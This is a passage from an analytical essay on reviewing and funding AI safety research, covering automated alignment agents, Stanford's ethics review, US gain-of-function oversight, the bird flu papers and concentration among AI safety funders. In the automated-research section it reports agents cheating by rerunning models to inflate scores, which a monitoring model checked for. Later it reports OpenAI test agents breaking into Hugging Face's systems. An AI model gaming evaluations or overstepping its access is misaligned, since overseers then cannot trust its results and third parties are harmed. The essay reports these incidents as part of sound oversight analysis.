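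Some results bear more directly on how companies build new models. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. A company that needs only a few days and little money to make a new model safe enough to sell may be able to release models faster.

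The agents' methods don't appear to have made models more capable. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, some substantially, though each drop was within the margin of error. The research process is probably the main way this work could advance capabilities. A developer could replace the safety tests with coding or mathematics tests and run a similar loop to build a stronger model. One critic doubts that using AI to solve alignment would be distinguishable in practice from AI improving itself. Researchers who study self-improving AI add that automation may speed up capabilities more than alignment, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure.

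Chen and colleagues partly accept this. They warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, because some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. They reply that the failures they chose already have objective tests, so an error is less likely to go unnoticed than in research that people have to judge. They cite Bowkis and Buhl, who argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that agents under pressure to succeed will tend to make the mistakes human reviewers are least likely to catch. Bowkis and Buhl also expect copies of the same model to make related mistakes, and fear that developers could combine the results into an overconfident judgement that a system is safe.

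Tom might object that the objective tests make the project safer to run but not safer to publish. Anthropic answers that AI is already beginning to build itself, so safety research has to be automated to keep up. This argument is strong if companies would automate capabilities research anyway, but weaker if publishing a working system helps smaller developers do so too. Senior figures at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

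This work is also relevant to the dispute over publishing interpretability research. Hobbhahn and Chan had warned that future AI systems might read published safety research, and Chen and colleagues' agents did. A run on sycophancy closed 29.4 percent of the safety gap, but only 20.7 percent when the team removed the initial literature survey. Chance may explain part of the difference, since this was a single comparison. The agents also used activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals as it writes, to produce better training examples. Published work on models' internals therefore helped with alignment here, as supporters of publication had hoped.

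Anthropic announced the results of the August project and released the software, although it could have stopped the project or kept it private, since the team worked in its fellowship programme. Its announcement explains why it wants to automate alignment research, but not who approved this project or whether anyone argued against it. Chen and colleagues thank ten people for feedback, including Bowkis, so at least one prominent sceptic commented on the work. They don't say what he advised, and thanking him doesn't mean he could have blocked the project.

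The team built one kind of review into the project. Before an agent could test a method, another copy of Claude read the code and rejected it if it used forbidden data. A later check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same model to get a higher score by chance. These checks address whether a result is honest, but not whether the world is better off with software that automates research.

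Another version of the August report has a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which drops the word "reliably". Neither version appears to explain the change. A reviewer may have asked for it, or the researchers may have reconsidered the wording themselves.

### The refusals nobody sees

These disputes became well known because the research went ahead. If OpenAI had rejected RLHF in 2017, and nobody else had developed it for years, ChatGPT would not have been trained with it and nobody would have argued over how many weeks were lost because of it. Public cases therefore over-represent approvals, so they can't show how often review works.

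Judging review by its best-known disputes can be misleading. The single reviewer from earlier sections stops 84 of every 100 harmful projects and lets through 16. Outsiders can argue about the 16, but they never hear of the 84, so she will look careless if they judge her by the best-known failures.

When outsiders hear of a refusal, it is often because another team carried out the project anyway. Suppose someone refuses 84 harmful projects and other teams later carry out 21 of them. Those 21 become public, and people may recall the refusals, but the other 63 stay unknown. An observer who knew only about the 21 would conclude that refusing a harmful project never prevents it.

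Mistaken refusals are just as hard to find. The same reviewer also stopped 16 of every 100 good projects, and nobody can identify the accidents those projects would have prevented. A much worse reviewer who stopped mostly good projects could leave just as little evidence of her mistaken refusals. Outsiders might notice that the projects she approved did more harm than good, but when people dispute whether the research helps or harms, they would first have to agree on which projects were harmful.

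A reviewer who wanted credit for a successful refusal would have to describe the dangerous idea to someone, then show that it would have worked and that nobody else would have found it soon. Even the researcher who had the idea may not know whether it would have worked. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy could list the lines of research she abandoned as too risky, but she would have to develop them to find out whether she was right.

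## What has been measured where research review is formal?

Outside AI safety, some funders have reviewed disputed research under written rules and kept records of the results. Stanford University did this for AI grants, and the US government did it for experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Both records give the number of projects reviewed and what happened to them, but we can't tell from either how much harm the reviewers prevented.

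### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

University ethics boards protect the people who take part in experiments, and under US rules they should not consider the long-range effects of applying what researchers learn. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review was meant to fill this gap. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the review's first year, when an AI institute at the university withheld grant money until applicants had completed it.

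The institute first judged proposals on merit and chose the ones it wanted to fund. Applicants had written a short statement of their project's risks to society and how they would reduce them. At least two academics read each proposal and scored their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel met to discuss the most worrying ones. The panel then either recommended funding or asked the applicants to respond. It could advise against a grant, but the institute made the final decision.

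*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that ordinary grant applications give researchers little reason to mention possible harms, because funders' criteria tend to cover only benefits. Even at Stanford, early applicants named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so Bernstein and his colleagues began requiring applicants to say what they would do about it.

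The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year, six for large grants and 35 for smaller "seed" grants. It asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the seed projects, three of which went through more than one round. It eventually supported all 41.

Some applicants changed their plans. A team developing a sensor for stress at work had promised only to take privacy seriously. After the panel objected, the team committed to explaining its privacy protections in every paper it published. In interviews covering 15 projects, four researchers named a specific change they had made to their work, and one of them was considering making privacy the main research question. Another said the panel's comments might have changed the project if the team hadn't already collected its data.

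Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* reports a survey answered by researchers on 23 of the 35 seed projects. All were willing to go through the process again, and 58 percent said it had influenced their project's design. The second figure is imprecise because so few researchers answered, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 37 to 77 percent.

The study couldn't show whether the review reduced harm. It had no comparison group, and nobody measured the researchers' attitudes before they took part, though a few had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. Bernstein and colleagues also didn't test whether different panel members would give the same proposal similar feedback. At least one panel member wanted to veto several projects, so a panel with different members or stricter rules might have refused some.

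One medical researcher complained that the panel raised concerns but didn't help the team decide whether the benefits outweighed them. Ruth and Tom would have the same complaint, since they already agree on what the reading method does.

The ESR works best when a team can remove the harm and keep the benefit. For example, a team can promise to protect workers' data and still build its stress sensor. No such fix exists for the reading method, so the panel would have to accept that it makes training cheaper, restrict who learns it, or recommend against the grant.

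By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the AI institute whose grants it reviews. Deliberate misuse was a concern in 61 percent of the institute's projects. One team planned a tool to predict which new chemicals would be toxic, and realised that it could also help someone design poisons. The team offered to publicise the tool's proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel wanted more. The researchers consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, decided that existing guidance was inadequate, and asked the ESR for help. The ESR then began developing a framework for preventing misuse of AI in biomedicine.

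If no feasible safeguard is enough, the ESR tells the applicants and the funder that it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. Stanford HAI doesn't report how often this has happened, or whether review made later projects less harmful.

### Four projects in seven years

Virologists sometimes alter a virus so that it spreads more easily or causes worse disease. They hope to learn which natural strains to watch for and how to design vaccines against them. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape or that someone could recreate it as a weapon. Informed people therefore disagree about whether this research does more good than harm.

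In 2017 the US government introduced a special funding review for such work, called Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO). A proposal first had to pass scientific peer review at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). If the funding agency expected the work to involve an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic, it referred the proposal to a review group in the Department of Health and Human Services. The agency also sent a risk-benefit analysis and a plan for reducing the risks.

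The group reviewed only four projects, as the department's preparedness office records in ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*.

| Referred | Project | Ruling | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | How H7N9 bird flu could spread through the air | Acceptable with changes | The agency released the money in 2019 |
| 2018 | How bird flu spreads among mammals | Acceptable with changes | The agency released the money in 2019; support ended in 2020 |
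| 2019 | A network of influenza research centres | Enhanced-pathogen work not acceptable as proposed | NIH funded the rest of the project |
| 2024 | Mainly enhanced-pathogen work; details withheld | Enhanced-pathogen work not acceptable as proposed | The agency funded none of it |

The group was willing to reject projects, and it attached conditions to those it approved. Four cases are too few to judge its accuracy. Both approved projects had passed peer review in 2013, but a government pause stopped the disputed experiments in October 2014, and funding for them wasn't available again until 2019. If the experiments were beneficial, their results were delayed by more than four years.

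The P3CO review group saw only the projects that the funding agency sent it, which was the policy's main weakness. In January 2023 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts charged with evaluating P3CO and recommending changes (NSABB 2023), discussed a draft of its report. The draft found that the policy gave researchers and their institutions too small a role in identifying and overseeing risky work, according to Ripon Advance's *McMorris Rodgers*. The advocacy group U.S. Right to Know reported that the board also found that NIH referred few projects for closer review (*NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*).

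In an earlier draft, NSABB (2022) called the department's review process "generally appropriate as designed" but criticised how the guidance dealt with risks and benefits.

Few referrals could mean that NIH overlooked dangerous projects, or that few of its projects met the definition. The definition covered research "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen, but reviewers had no agreed standard for applying that phrase. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the department write one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*. Without a standard, outsiders couldn't work out how many projects NIH should have referred.

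When an agency fails to refer most harmful projects to the review committee, a more accurate committee makes little difference. Suppose the agency refers one harmful project in ten, and the committee is as accurate as the single reviewer in the earlier model, who stops 84 percent of the harmful projects she sees. They then stop about 8 percent of all harmful projects. An infallible committee would raise this to only 10 percent. Referring half of the harmful projects to the original committee would raise it to 42 percent.

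Stanford avoided this problem because its panel saw every proposal the institute wanted to fund. That is easier with 41 proposals than with NIH's thousands, but the number a typical AI safety funder handles is closer to Stanford's.

EBRC (2023), a consortium of engineering biologists, warned that if universities had to do more of the screening, they might shut down lines of research they couldn't review. They might also set the threshold for review too high and miss the chance to add safeguards. But EBRC also thought local review might be faster and might make researchers think about safety when designing their experiments.

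### From review to a ban

In 2024 the government combined its rules on enhanced pathogens and other dual-use biology into a single policy. In May 2025 an executive order suspended federal funding for research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" work and called for new rules.

Those rules came in July 2026, in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It replaces both the 2024 policy and P3CO, and prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Work that could fall into that category needs a recommendation from a new independent review body, which should normally decide within 90 days and must publish a yearly report on its recommendations.

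The new policy also deals with the referral problem. Researchers must declare in writing whether their project could be dangerous, their institution must certify the application, and the funding agency must look for cases they missed. Each year the review body may also check a random sample of up to a quarter of the projects that researchers said were not dangerous. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

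A project counts as dangerous if it could produce any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, and could also have "significant negative societal consequences". These consequences can include an information hazard. According to a footnote, reviewers should weigh possible medical benefits against the harm. The list identifies which projects to examine, but reviewers still have to judge whether a project would do more harm than good.

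Simon Wain-Hobson, a critic of these experiments, welcomes the policy. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), he reads it as prohibiting work like the best-known bird flu studies. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy's categories are too broad and that shutting down the research they cover will weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

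If Wain-Hobson is right, the government now bans experiments similar to ones it approved in 2018. The P3CO group had concluded that no safer method could answer the same questions equally well. The new policy presents no new evidence about how likely such work is to cause an outbreak. The ruling may have changed mainly because different people weighed the same risks and benefits.

When the government issued the policy, agencies still had until mid-October 2026 to set up the review body and until mid-November to publish guidance. It is unclear whether they met either deadline. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects NIH has flagged as potentially dangerous stay paused until NIH's own requirements are in place. The pause stopped both beneficial and harmful projects, and if it was still in force in mid-November, it had lasted 18 months.

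The ban also covers only federal money. A November summary by the law firm Jones Day (2026) repeats the policy's statement that stopping all such research in the United States would take further legislation.

### The bird flu papers

P3CO reviewed proposals, but an earlier dispute began after the research was complete. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* describing mutations that let H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu spreads among people. NIH had funded both studies. The government asked NSABB for advice while the journals were considering the papers.

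In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the findings without the details that would let someone recreate the viruses. Only selected scientists would receive the full versions, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*. The board wanted health officials to know that H5N1 could evolve to spread among mammals, but feared that someone might use the methods to make a weapon. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012) mentions a second worry, that the viruses might escape by accident.

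The board changed its mind within four months. Kawaoka and Fouchier presented new data at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 and revised their papers. In March the board spent two days questioning them, consulting other experts and receiving a classified briefing. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further revision.

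The majority concluded that the revised papers wouldn't help anyone do harm in the near future, because the mutations didn't appear to produce a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They thought the findings could help health officials recognise dangerous strains in the wild. They also feared that countries would share less flu information if the United States seemed to be withholding something useful. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka thought the board understood the health benefits better after learning how few mutations the circulating viruses still needed.

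The six dissenters thought Fouchier's viruses did appear both transmissible and as dangerous as the original strain, so his paper would directly help someone misuse the work. They also doubted the benefits, because natural viruses might evolve differently and the existing surveillance system couldn't detect a highly transmissible flu before it spread.

The two sides had read the same papers, questioned the same authors and attended the same briefing, but they still disagreed about what the viruses could do and how useful the findings were. The result therefore depended on the voting rule. The board would have rejected Fouchier's paper if every member had held a veto, or if approval had required more than two-thirds of the vote.

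### Reviewing before funding or before publication

NSABB thought the review had come too late, and said that reviewers should identify such problems early in the research rather than after the experiments, "let alone when a manuscript is ready for publication". By the time the board met, the viruses existed, so suppressing the papers could not prevent a laboratory accident. Editors, reviewers and officials had also seen some or all of the results. Both teams had used well-known techniques, so another competent laboratory might have learned a lot just from hearing that the experiments had worked.

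The compromise the board first recommended, in December, also depended on a system for giving sensitive details to people with a legitimate need for them. In March the board said that the world still urgently needed one, and that creating it would raise difficult legal questions. The compromise was hard to carry out without that system, which may have made full publication more attractive.

Reviewers who wait until the research is finished should know more about what they're judging, but the extra information helped the bird flu board less than one might expect. The board had the results and the authors in front of it, and a third of its members still thought the majority had misjudged the danger of one paper.

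Review before funding can miss discoveries that nobody expected, such as the reading method's saving in training costs. The 2026 biology policy requires researchers to stop federally funded work that turns out to be potentially dangerous and to tell the funder, within 24 hours if the work may fall into the prohibited category. Stanford's panel planned a milder measure, a yearly update on each project's risks. An AI safety funder could put either condition in a grant agreement.

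AI research already has some review at the publication stage. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began requiring authors to write about their work's broader impact, and it began sending papers that raised concerns to ethics experts. *Atomist or holist* reports that such impact statements suffer from poor guidance, pressure from institutions and the biases of authors and referees. The conference can reject a paper, but it can't stop the authors from posting it online.

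### What AI safety can borrow

Stanford's experience suggests that researchers will accept review as a condition of funding if it is quick and they can answer objections. Stanford's panel usually took one to two weeks. P3CO is a caution against letting the people who want to fund a project decide whether anyone else should examine it. An AI safety funder could send every proposal it intends to approve to an outside reader, as Stanford did, and have someone check a random sample of those the reader considered harmless.

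Funders and companies could also publish their refusals. The P3CO record lists two, and it withholds the details of the unfunded 2024 proposal. Outsiders can therefore see that the reviewers sometimes say no, although this doesn't prove that the refusals were right, and successful refusals remain hard to recognise. An AI company could similarly report how many safety papers it had delayed or refused, without describing them.

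The government's power over biologists is much harder to copy in AI safety. A university that breaks the 2026 rules risks losing federal money for all its life sciences research, so it has a strong reason to watch its own staff. AI safety has no single public funder with this much influence. A team that one private funder rejects can apply to another, and AI companies pay for their own research. Bernstein and colleagues argue that their review doesn't threaten academic freedom, partly because researchers can get money elsewhere. But that money would also let a rejected team carry on with a harmful project.

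Biologists also need suitable laboratories. A federal programme that inspects facilities handling dangerous pathogens oversaw both bird flu studies, so officials could supervise the work whatever the journals decided. AI researchers need no comparable licence, and much of their work requires only a computer and access to a model. Even the 2026 biology policy generally doesn't prohibit purely computational research, including using software to design new pathogens, unless it involves a country or organisation the government considers a threat.

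Finally, people can copy AI results much faster than bird flu results. Someone who wanted to misuse Fouchier's paper would still have needed a virus, a laboratory and considerable skill. If the team released the reading method as code, a developer could try it the same day. Most of the bird flu board accepted publication because they thought nobody could do harm with the papers soon. Tom couldn't count on that delay if he were reviewing the reading method.

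## What goes wrong when a few people judge for the field?

In 2025 Coefficient Giving supplied about 72 percent of the money from AI safety's main philanthropic funders. That share comes from adding up the figures for 13 funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* as of November 2026. Many of the figures are estimates, and some money may be counted twice where one funder gives to another.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected for 2026 | Full-time staff or equivalent | General applications |
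|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | 75 | No |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | 3 | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | 18 | No |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 11 | No |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | 12 | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | 10 | Yes |
| Seven others | $32 million | $138 million | 11 | Five of the seven |

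Coefficient's share should fall to about 54 percent in 2026, or lower because its $1 billion covers all catastrophic risks, not only those from AI. The largest newcomer is the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, though by November it hadn't published a list of its AI safety grants. Nvidia has promised British researchers computing power worth $250 million over five years. The UK's AI Security Institute has a pooled fund of more than £27 million for alignment research, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft among its backers. In the United States, two government agencies offer universities awards of about $1.5 million for research on subjects such as interpretability. These figures exclude what companies spend on their own safety teams.

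A team that Coefficient refuses therefore has more places to go than it did in 2025, but fewer than the table suggests. The other 12 funders expect to give about $850 million in 2026, but the six that accept general applications account for only about $142 million of that. Some of that money also comes from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who is Coefficient's main donor with his wife, Cari Tuna. He is paying for $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round.

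The 13 funders have the equivalent of about 140 full-time staff working on AI safety, and more than half of them are at Coefficient. Tuna and Moskovitz make the final decisions about most of its money. Their foundation, Good Ventures, has given away more than $5 billion and has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*.

Coefficient Giving acknowledged in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it and Good Ventures provided a "concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding. It also admitted that it had been too slow to act on the view that more capable AI was making technical safety research more valuable. Meanwhile, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), a smaller fund with several donors, was already paying for such research. The admission suited Coefficient's aim of attracting donors, but it describes a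 specific case in which an independent funder made up for the main funder's error.

### When a donor leaves a field

In June 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several kinds of work. It said the cuts came to less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking and didn't reflect the value of the grantees' work. Its leaders had taken on more areas than they had the time and energy to engage with. Good Ventures told the grantees immediately affected but published no list of what it had cut. Readers pieced together a list that included work on wild animals, invertebrates and *digital minds*, meaning research on whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration.

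Alexander Berger, who has run Coefficient since it was called Open Philanthropy, confirmed in *An update from Good Ventures* that his staff had been interested in exploring digital minds. Good Ventures, not his staff, decided to stop funding such research. The people whose job was to assess it could no longer fund it with Good Ventures' money, however good the application.

Moskovitz defended the decision in the discussion that followed. He wrote that he couldn't know every grantee and had disagreed with too many past grants to trust Open Philanthropy's judgement by default, but still felt responsible for what grantees did. He had once suggested giving an endowment to an independent body, but his team persuaded him that critics would blame him for its choices anyway. People in San Francisco, for example, associated him with Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney, because of a 2019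 grant to a group that later supported Boudin, though the grant was for unrelated work.

These are understandable reasons for a donor to give more narrowly, but they have little to do with whether the research would help or harm. Moskovitz said he generally believed the abandoned areas were valuable in expectation but preferred to lose some of that value, so by his own estimate some of these decisions were false refusals.

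Habryka's organisation, Lightcone, works on AI safety but lost funding, and Open Philanthropy could apparently no longer support it. Habryka called the policy a blacklist and argued that it excluded people for their methods, associations or conclusions, even when they were working on the same problem as Good Ventures.

A whole area can also lose its main funder because staff think the work isn't good enough. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in*, a list from December 2024, reports that Open Philanthropy had judged most research on agent foundations, the kind of theory MIRI was known for, to be below its funding bar. The list's author thought some of it might still deserve money. Applicants can at least respond to a judgement about quality by producing better work, which wouldn't have helped anyone studying digital minds.

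Good Ventures partly reversed its decision in October 2025, nearly 16 months later, when it agreed to consider digital minds and a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work. Moskovitz has also tentatively offered about $5 million to Lightcone Commons, the funding platform that Habryka announced in July 2026. Nobody appears to have counted the projects that ended or never began in the meantime.

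### A reviewer nobody could question

Open Philanthropy explained two grants to MIRI very differently. Before giving $500,000 in 2016, it consulted its technical advisers and obtained reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student (MIRI, 2016). The reviewers stayed anonymous, but Open Philanthropy published most of their reviews and a long account of its own reasoning, including its strong reservations. MIRI answered the reviews in writing. One reviewer thought it hard to predict how useful a method for checking proofs would be in practice. MIRI agreed in a reply that Open Philanthropy hosted, and admitted that the follow-up work had been slow.

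In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) attributes the decision largely to one machine-learning researcher's very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the wider field and with at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the area by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement. It was still sceptical of MIRI's research, given the balance of its advisers' opinions.

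A philosopher of science asked Open Philanthropy what criteria it had used to assess MIRI. Open Philanthropy replied that it didn't have permission to share the reviewer's identity or reasoning, and the philosopher quotes this reply in *How effective and efficient is the funding policy of Open Philanthropy*. The philosopher thought a panel, rather than one person, should have assessed MIRI's methods and publication record.

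Withholding the reviewer's name is defensible, since people may not speak frankly about colleagues in public. Withholding the reasoning is harder to justify, because the 2016 reviews had shown that a funder can publish reasons without names. Open Philanthropy could have asked the reviewer for a summary it was free to publish, and given the review less weight if the reviewer refused. Some experts would have declined to take part on those terms, and few people were qualified to judge MIRI's work.

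Open Philanthropy wrote that it had previously found nobody comparably qualified who was as excited about MIRI's research as this expert. A funder that keeps consulting people until one is excited lets the most optimistic person decide. However, logical induction appeared after the 2016 reviews, so the expert may have been more impressed because the work was better. Readers could have judged which explanation was right if they had seen the reasoning.

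### Refusals without criteria

In 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied the US Congress, published a long complaint about how AI safety funders make decisions. He wasn't a neutral observer, since his group had run out of money and Open Philanthropy, Longview, the LTFF, SFF and Macroscopic had all declined to support it. But he had also spent five years helping American counties choose which services for homeless people to fund, so he could compare the two kinds of funding decisions.

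In the county system, judges scored every application against a written rubric, and everyone could see the scores. A housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. The AI safety funders sent him short messages with no scores. Open Philanthropy praised his group's policy thinking but doubted its political skill, and Longview told him only that it had more promising opportunities. One SFF Recommender admitted to relying mainly on what people in Washington had said. Open Philanthropy had published its criteria, such as an applicant's track record and awareness of risks, but it didn't tell him how his group had done on each.

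The grantmakers he spoke to defended their methods. One feared that a rubric would lead applicants to do things just to score well, such as holding hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. An LTFF manager doubted that any functional fund had formal criteria, and said the LTFF deliberately chose managers with differing principles. Another had once liked the idea of estimating how much each project reduced the risk of catastrophe per dollar, but now thought such estimates were too hard to get right.

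The county rubric disproves the claim that no functional fund works this way, but the value of safety research is hard to estimate, because nobody can count the catastrophes a paper prevented the way a funder can count apartments a year later. Still, to write even a crude rubric for research that may be helpful or harmful on balance, a funder would have to decide how much lost time a gain in safety is worth.

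Suppose a rubric gives a project one point for each percentage point it adds to developers' chances of catching a deceptive model, so the reading method earns 10. The rubric then deducts a fixed amount for each of the six months lost. Ruth's estimates imply a deduction of a third of a point per month and a final score of +8, while Tom's imply ten points per month and a score of −50. A funder with a written rubric would have to choose a rate in or near this thirtyfold range, and applicants could see the rate. Without a written rubric, each grantmaker chooses a rate privately, perhaps without noticing.

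The critic estimated that a large funder could design and explain its rubrics for about half a percent of what it gives away. He wanted grantmakers to remain free to overrule the scores, as long as they wrote down why. This would prevent the most mechanical mistakes, but applicants could still learn what to claim.

### What applicants leave out

Applicants who depend on one funder have a reason to describe their work in terms of that funder's threat model and to keep their criticisms private. No published survey seems to measure how often this happens. The available accounts come mostly from people who criticised a funder anyway, so we can't use them to estimate how many others kept quiet.

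In the discussion of *An update from Good Ventures*, Habryka wrote that he had worked for years on SFF's process and on a similar programme, Lightspeed Grants, which he designed to bring in donors besides Tallinn. He said that Open Philanthropy's staff and people close to them discouraged this work, sometimes openly and sometimes by implication. After a six-month delay, they told him they wouldn't fund anything at his organisation except LessWrong, and he stopped developing Lightspeed partly for that reason. Another reader thought it natural for Open Philanthropy to leave such projects to Tallinn. Moskovitz said he was sorry if its staff had dissuaded Habryka. If Habryka is right, the main funder's preferences influenced which rival funders existed.

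The same pressure can affect a funder's own employees. Habryka told Moskovitz how he thought Open Philanthropy's staff felt about the 2024 cuts. Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had caused a "chilling effect", but said he hadn't intended it.

Clear criteria could make the problem worse. The head of the Center for AI Policy wrote that if he had known what donors expected, he might have changed his group's work to suit them. Adapting helps if the funder is right about the danger, but if it's wrong, every applicant who adapts will repeat its mistake. If the main funder announced that it would use Tom's rate, for example, some interpretability researchers would switch topics. Others would leave training costs out of their proposals, so reviewers would learn less about capability externalities.

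Applicants may also worry about what they say outside the application. According to Manifund, SFF withdrew a recommended grant to an alignment researcher in October 2026 over public statements that it called objectionable and contrary to its values. A funder can reasonably refuse to support conduct it finds abhorrent. But other applicants may not know which statements would lose them a grant, and the cautious ones will probably avoid saying things the funder would have accepted.

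### When the money comes from the labs

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the two outside groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate was Redwood Research, which had received a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient the previous November. For now the grant looks more like a safeguard for Redwood's independence than a threat to it, because Coefficient's money comes mostly from Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune and gives Redwood an income that doesn't depend on OpenAI. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* instead presents the funding as a problem for independence. Berger defended the arrangement, arguing that philanthropy can act faster than government and that labs shouldn't regulate themselves.

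The article's better point is that groups that investigate AI companies might come to depend on the value of those companies' shares. Berger expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. If the shares collapsed, funding for scrutiny would shrink just when people had more reason to want it. One online commenter also fears that donors from Anthropic would steer the field toward technical research and away from protest, regulation and treaties. Tom would have particular reason to worry about this, because AI companies' shareholders have the most to lose from the work he thinks would buy time.

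Some funders have adopted rules to limit these conflicts. In October 2026 Coefficient announced that by default it and Good Ventures would keep no stake in the AI companies they invest in and would donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, but this may rule out the field's largest future source of funds. In the SFF round that allocated $9.6 million, Recommenders voted on declared conflicts. Anyone with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but otherwise had to stay out of the discussion and couldn't fund the project, a rule that can exclude the person who knows the applicant best from the decision.

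Rules about owning shares wouldn't have covered Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, where the ties were between housemates and relatives. If a funder in a field this small excluded every reviewer who had a friend among the applicants, it might have few reviewers left.

### What a dispersed field would lose

Spreading the money among more donors would make each donor's mistakes matter less, but it would also bring back the unilateralist's curse. A participant in the Good Ventures discussion warned that a decentralised field can no longer limit support for projects that might damage everyone else. The participant gave the example of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose leaders gave large sums to similar causes before it collapsed in 2022, and thought their money had quickly gone to some projects that looked bad and were bad.

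Decisions about funding cheap projects are already spread across many people. According to Manifund, about 40 people can approve SFF's Speculation Grants, each from a budget of $400,000 to $500,000. Any one of them could presumably cover the reading method's $150,000 cost, unless SFF's organisers blocked the grant. A refusal from Coefficient would therefore do little to stop a project of this size.

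Expensive projects are in the opposite position. The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the LTFF in August 2026, rarely gives more than $300,000, and Manifund's largest grants are about $500,000. Coefficient gave one organisation $160 million in 2026. A laboratory that needs $20 million a year would struggle to replace Coefficient's support with smaller grants. The field can therefore approve too many small harmful projects while refusing too many large good ones. More small donors would lead to more of the small harmful projects being approved and would do little to help the large good ones.

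Small funders also have less time to examine what they fund. AISTOF expects to give away about $40 million in 2026 with roughly one full-time employee. An LTFF grantmaker once said that a numerical risk analysis of every application would be nice to have, but that there wasn't time, so it made sense to concentrate on the most promising ones. A large organisation can at least employ specialists to compare hundreds of proposals.

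Some funders also defend confidentiality. The LTFF's worries about exposing refused applicants apply to any funder. Moskovitz also said little about particular decisions, partly because he thought each explanation gave critics more to attack. He described the attitude he had met as "give an inch, fight a mile". This is partly an excuse that any powerful person could use, but hostile responses to published reasons may still lead funders to publish fewer of them.

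More donors don't necessarily bring more independent judgement. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) describes a major change of direction that led Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, to work with more donors besides Good Ventures. In 2025 it more than doubled the money it directed from such donors, to over $200 million across all causes, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. More than 20 people who give significant sums to AI safety take its advice, and those who follow it will repeat any mistakes in it. But when Open Philanthropy invited applications in AI governance, it said the other donors it advised were usually interested in only a narrow selection of its recommendations.

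### Second opinions and second chances

In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) tried asking outsiders about disputed grants. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs SFF's process, can refuse to facilitate a grant that Recommenders support, usually because it thinks the possible harm outweighs the benefit. SFF's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* explains that SFC wants advice from trusted organisations when there is "live debate" about that balance. SFC invited nine organisations to give a positive or negative opinion on each of 30 to 35 proposed grants, or to abstain.

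SFC's chief executive acknowledged that the 2026 process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and that the company hadn't facilitated some grants that evaluators recommended. SFC also had to correct earlier statements that the panel could approve or veto grants. The round closed in April, and applicants waited until the end of September for the published results.

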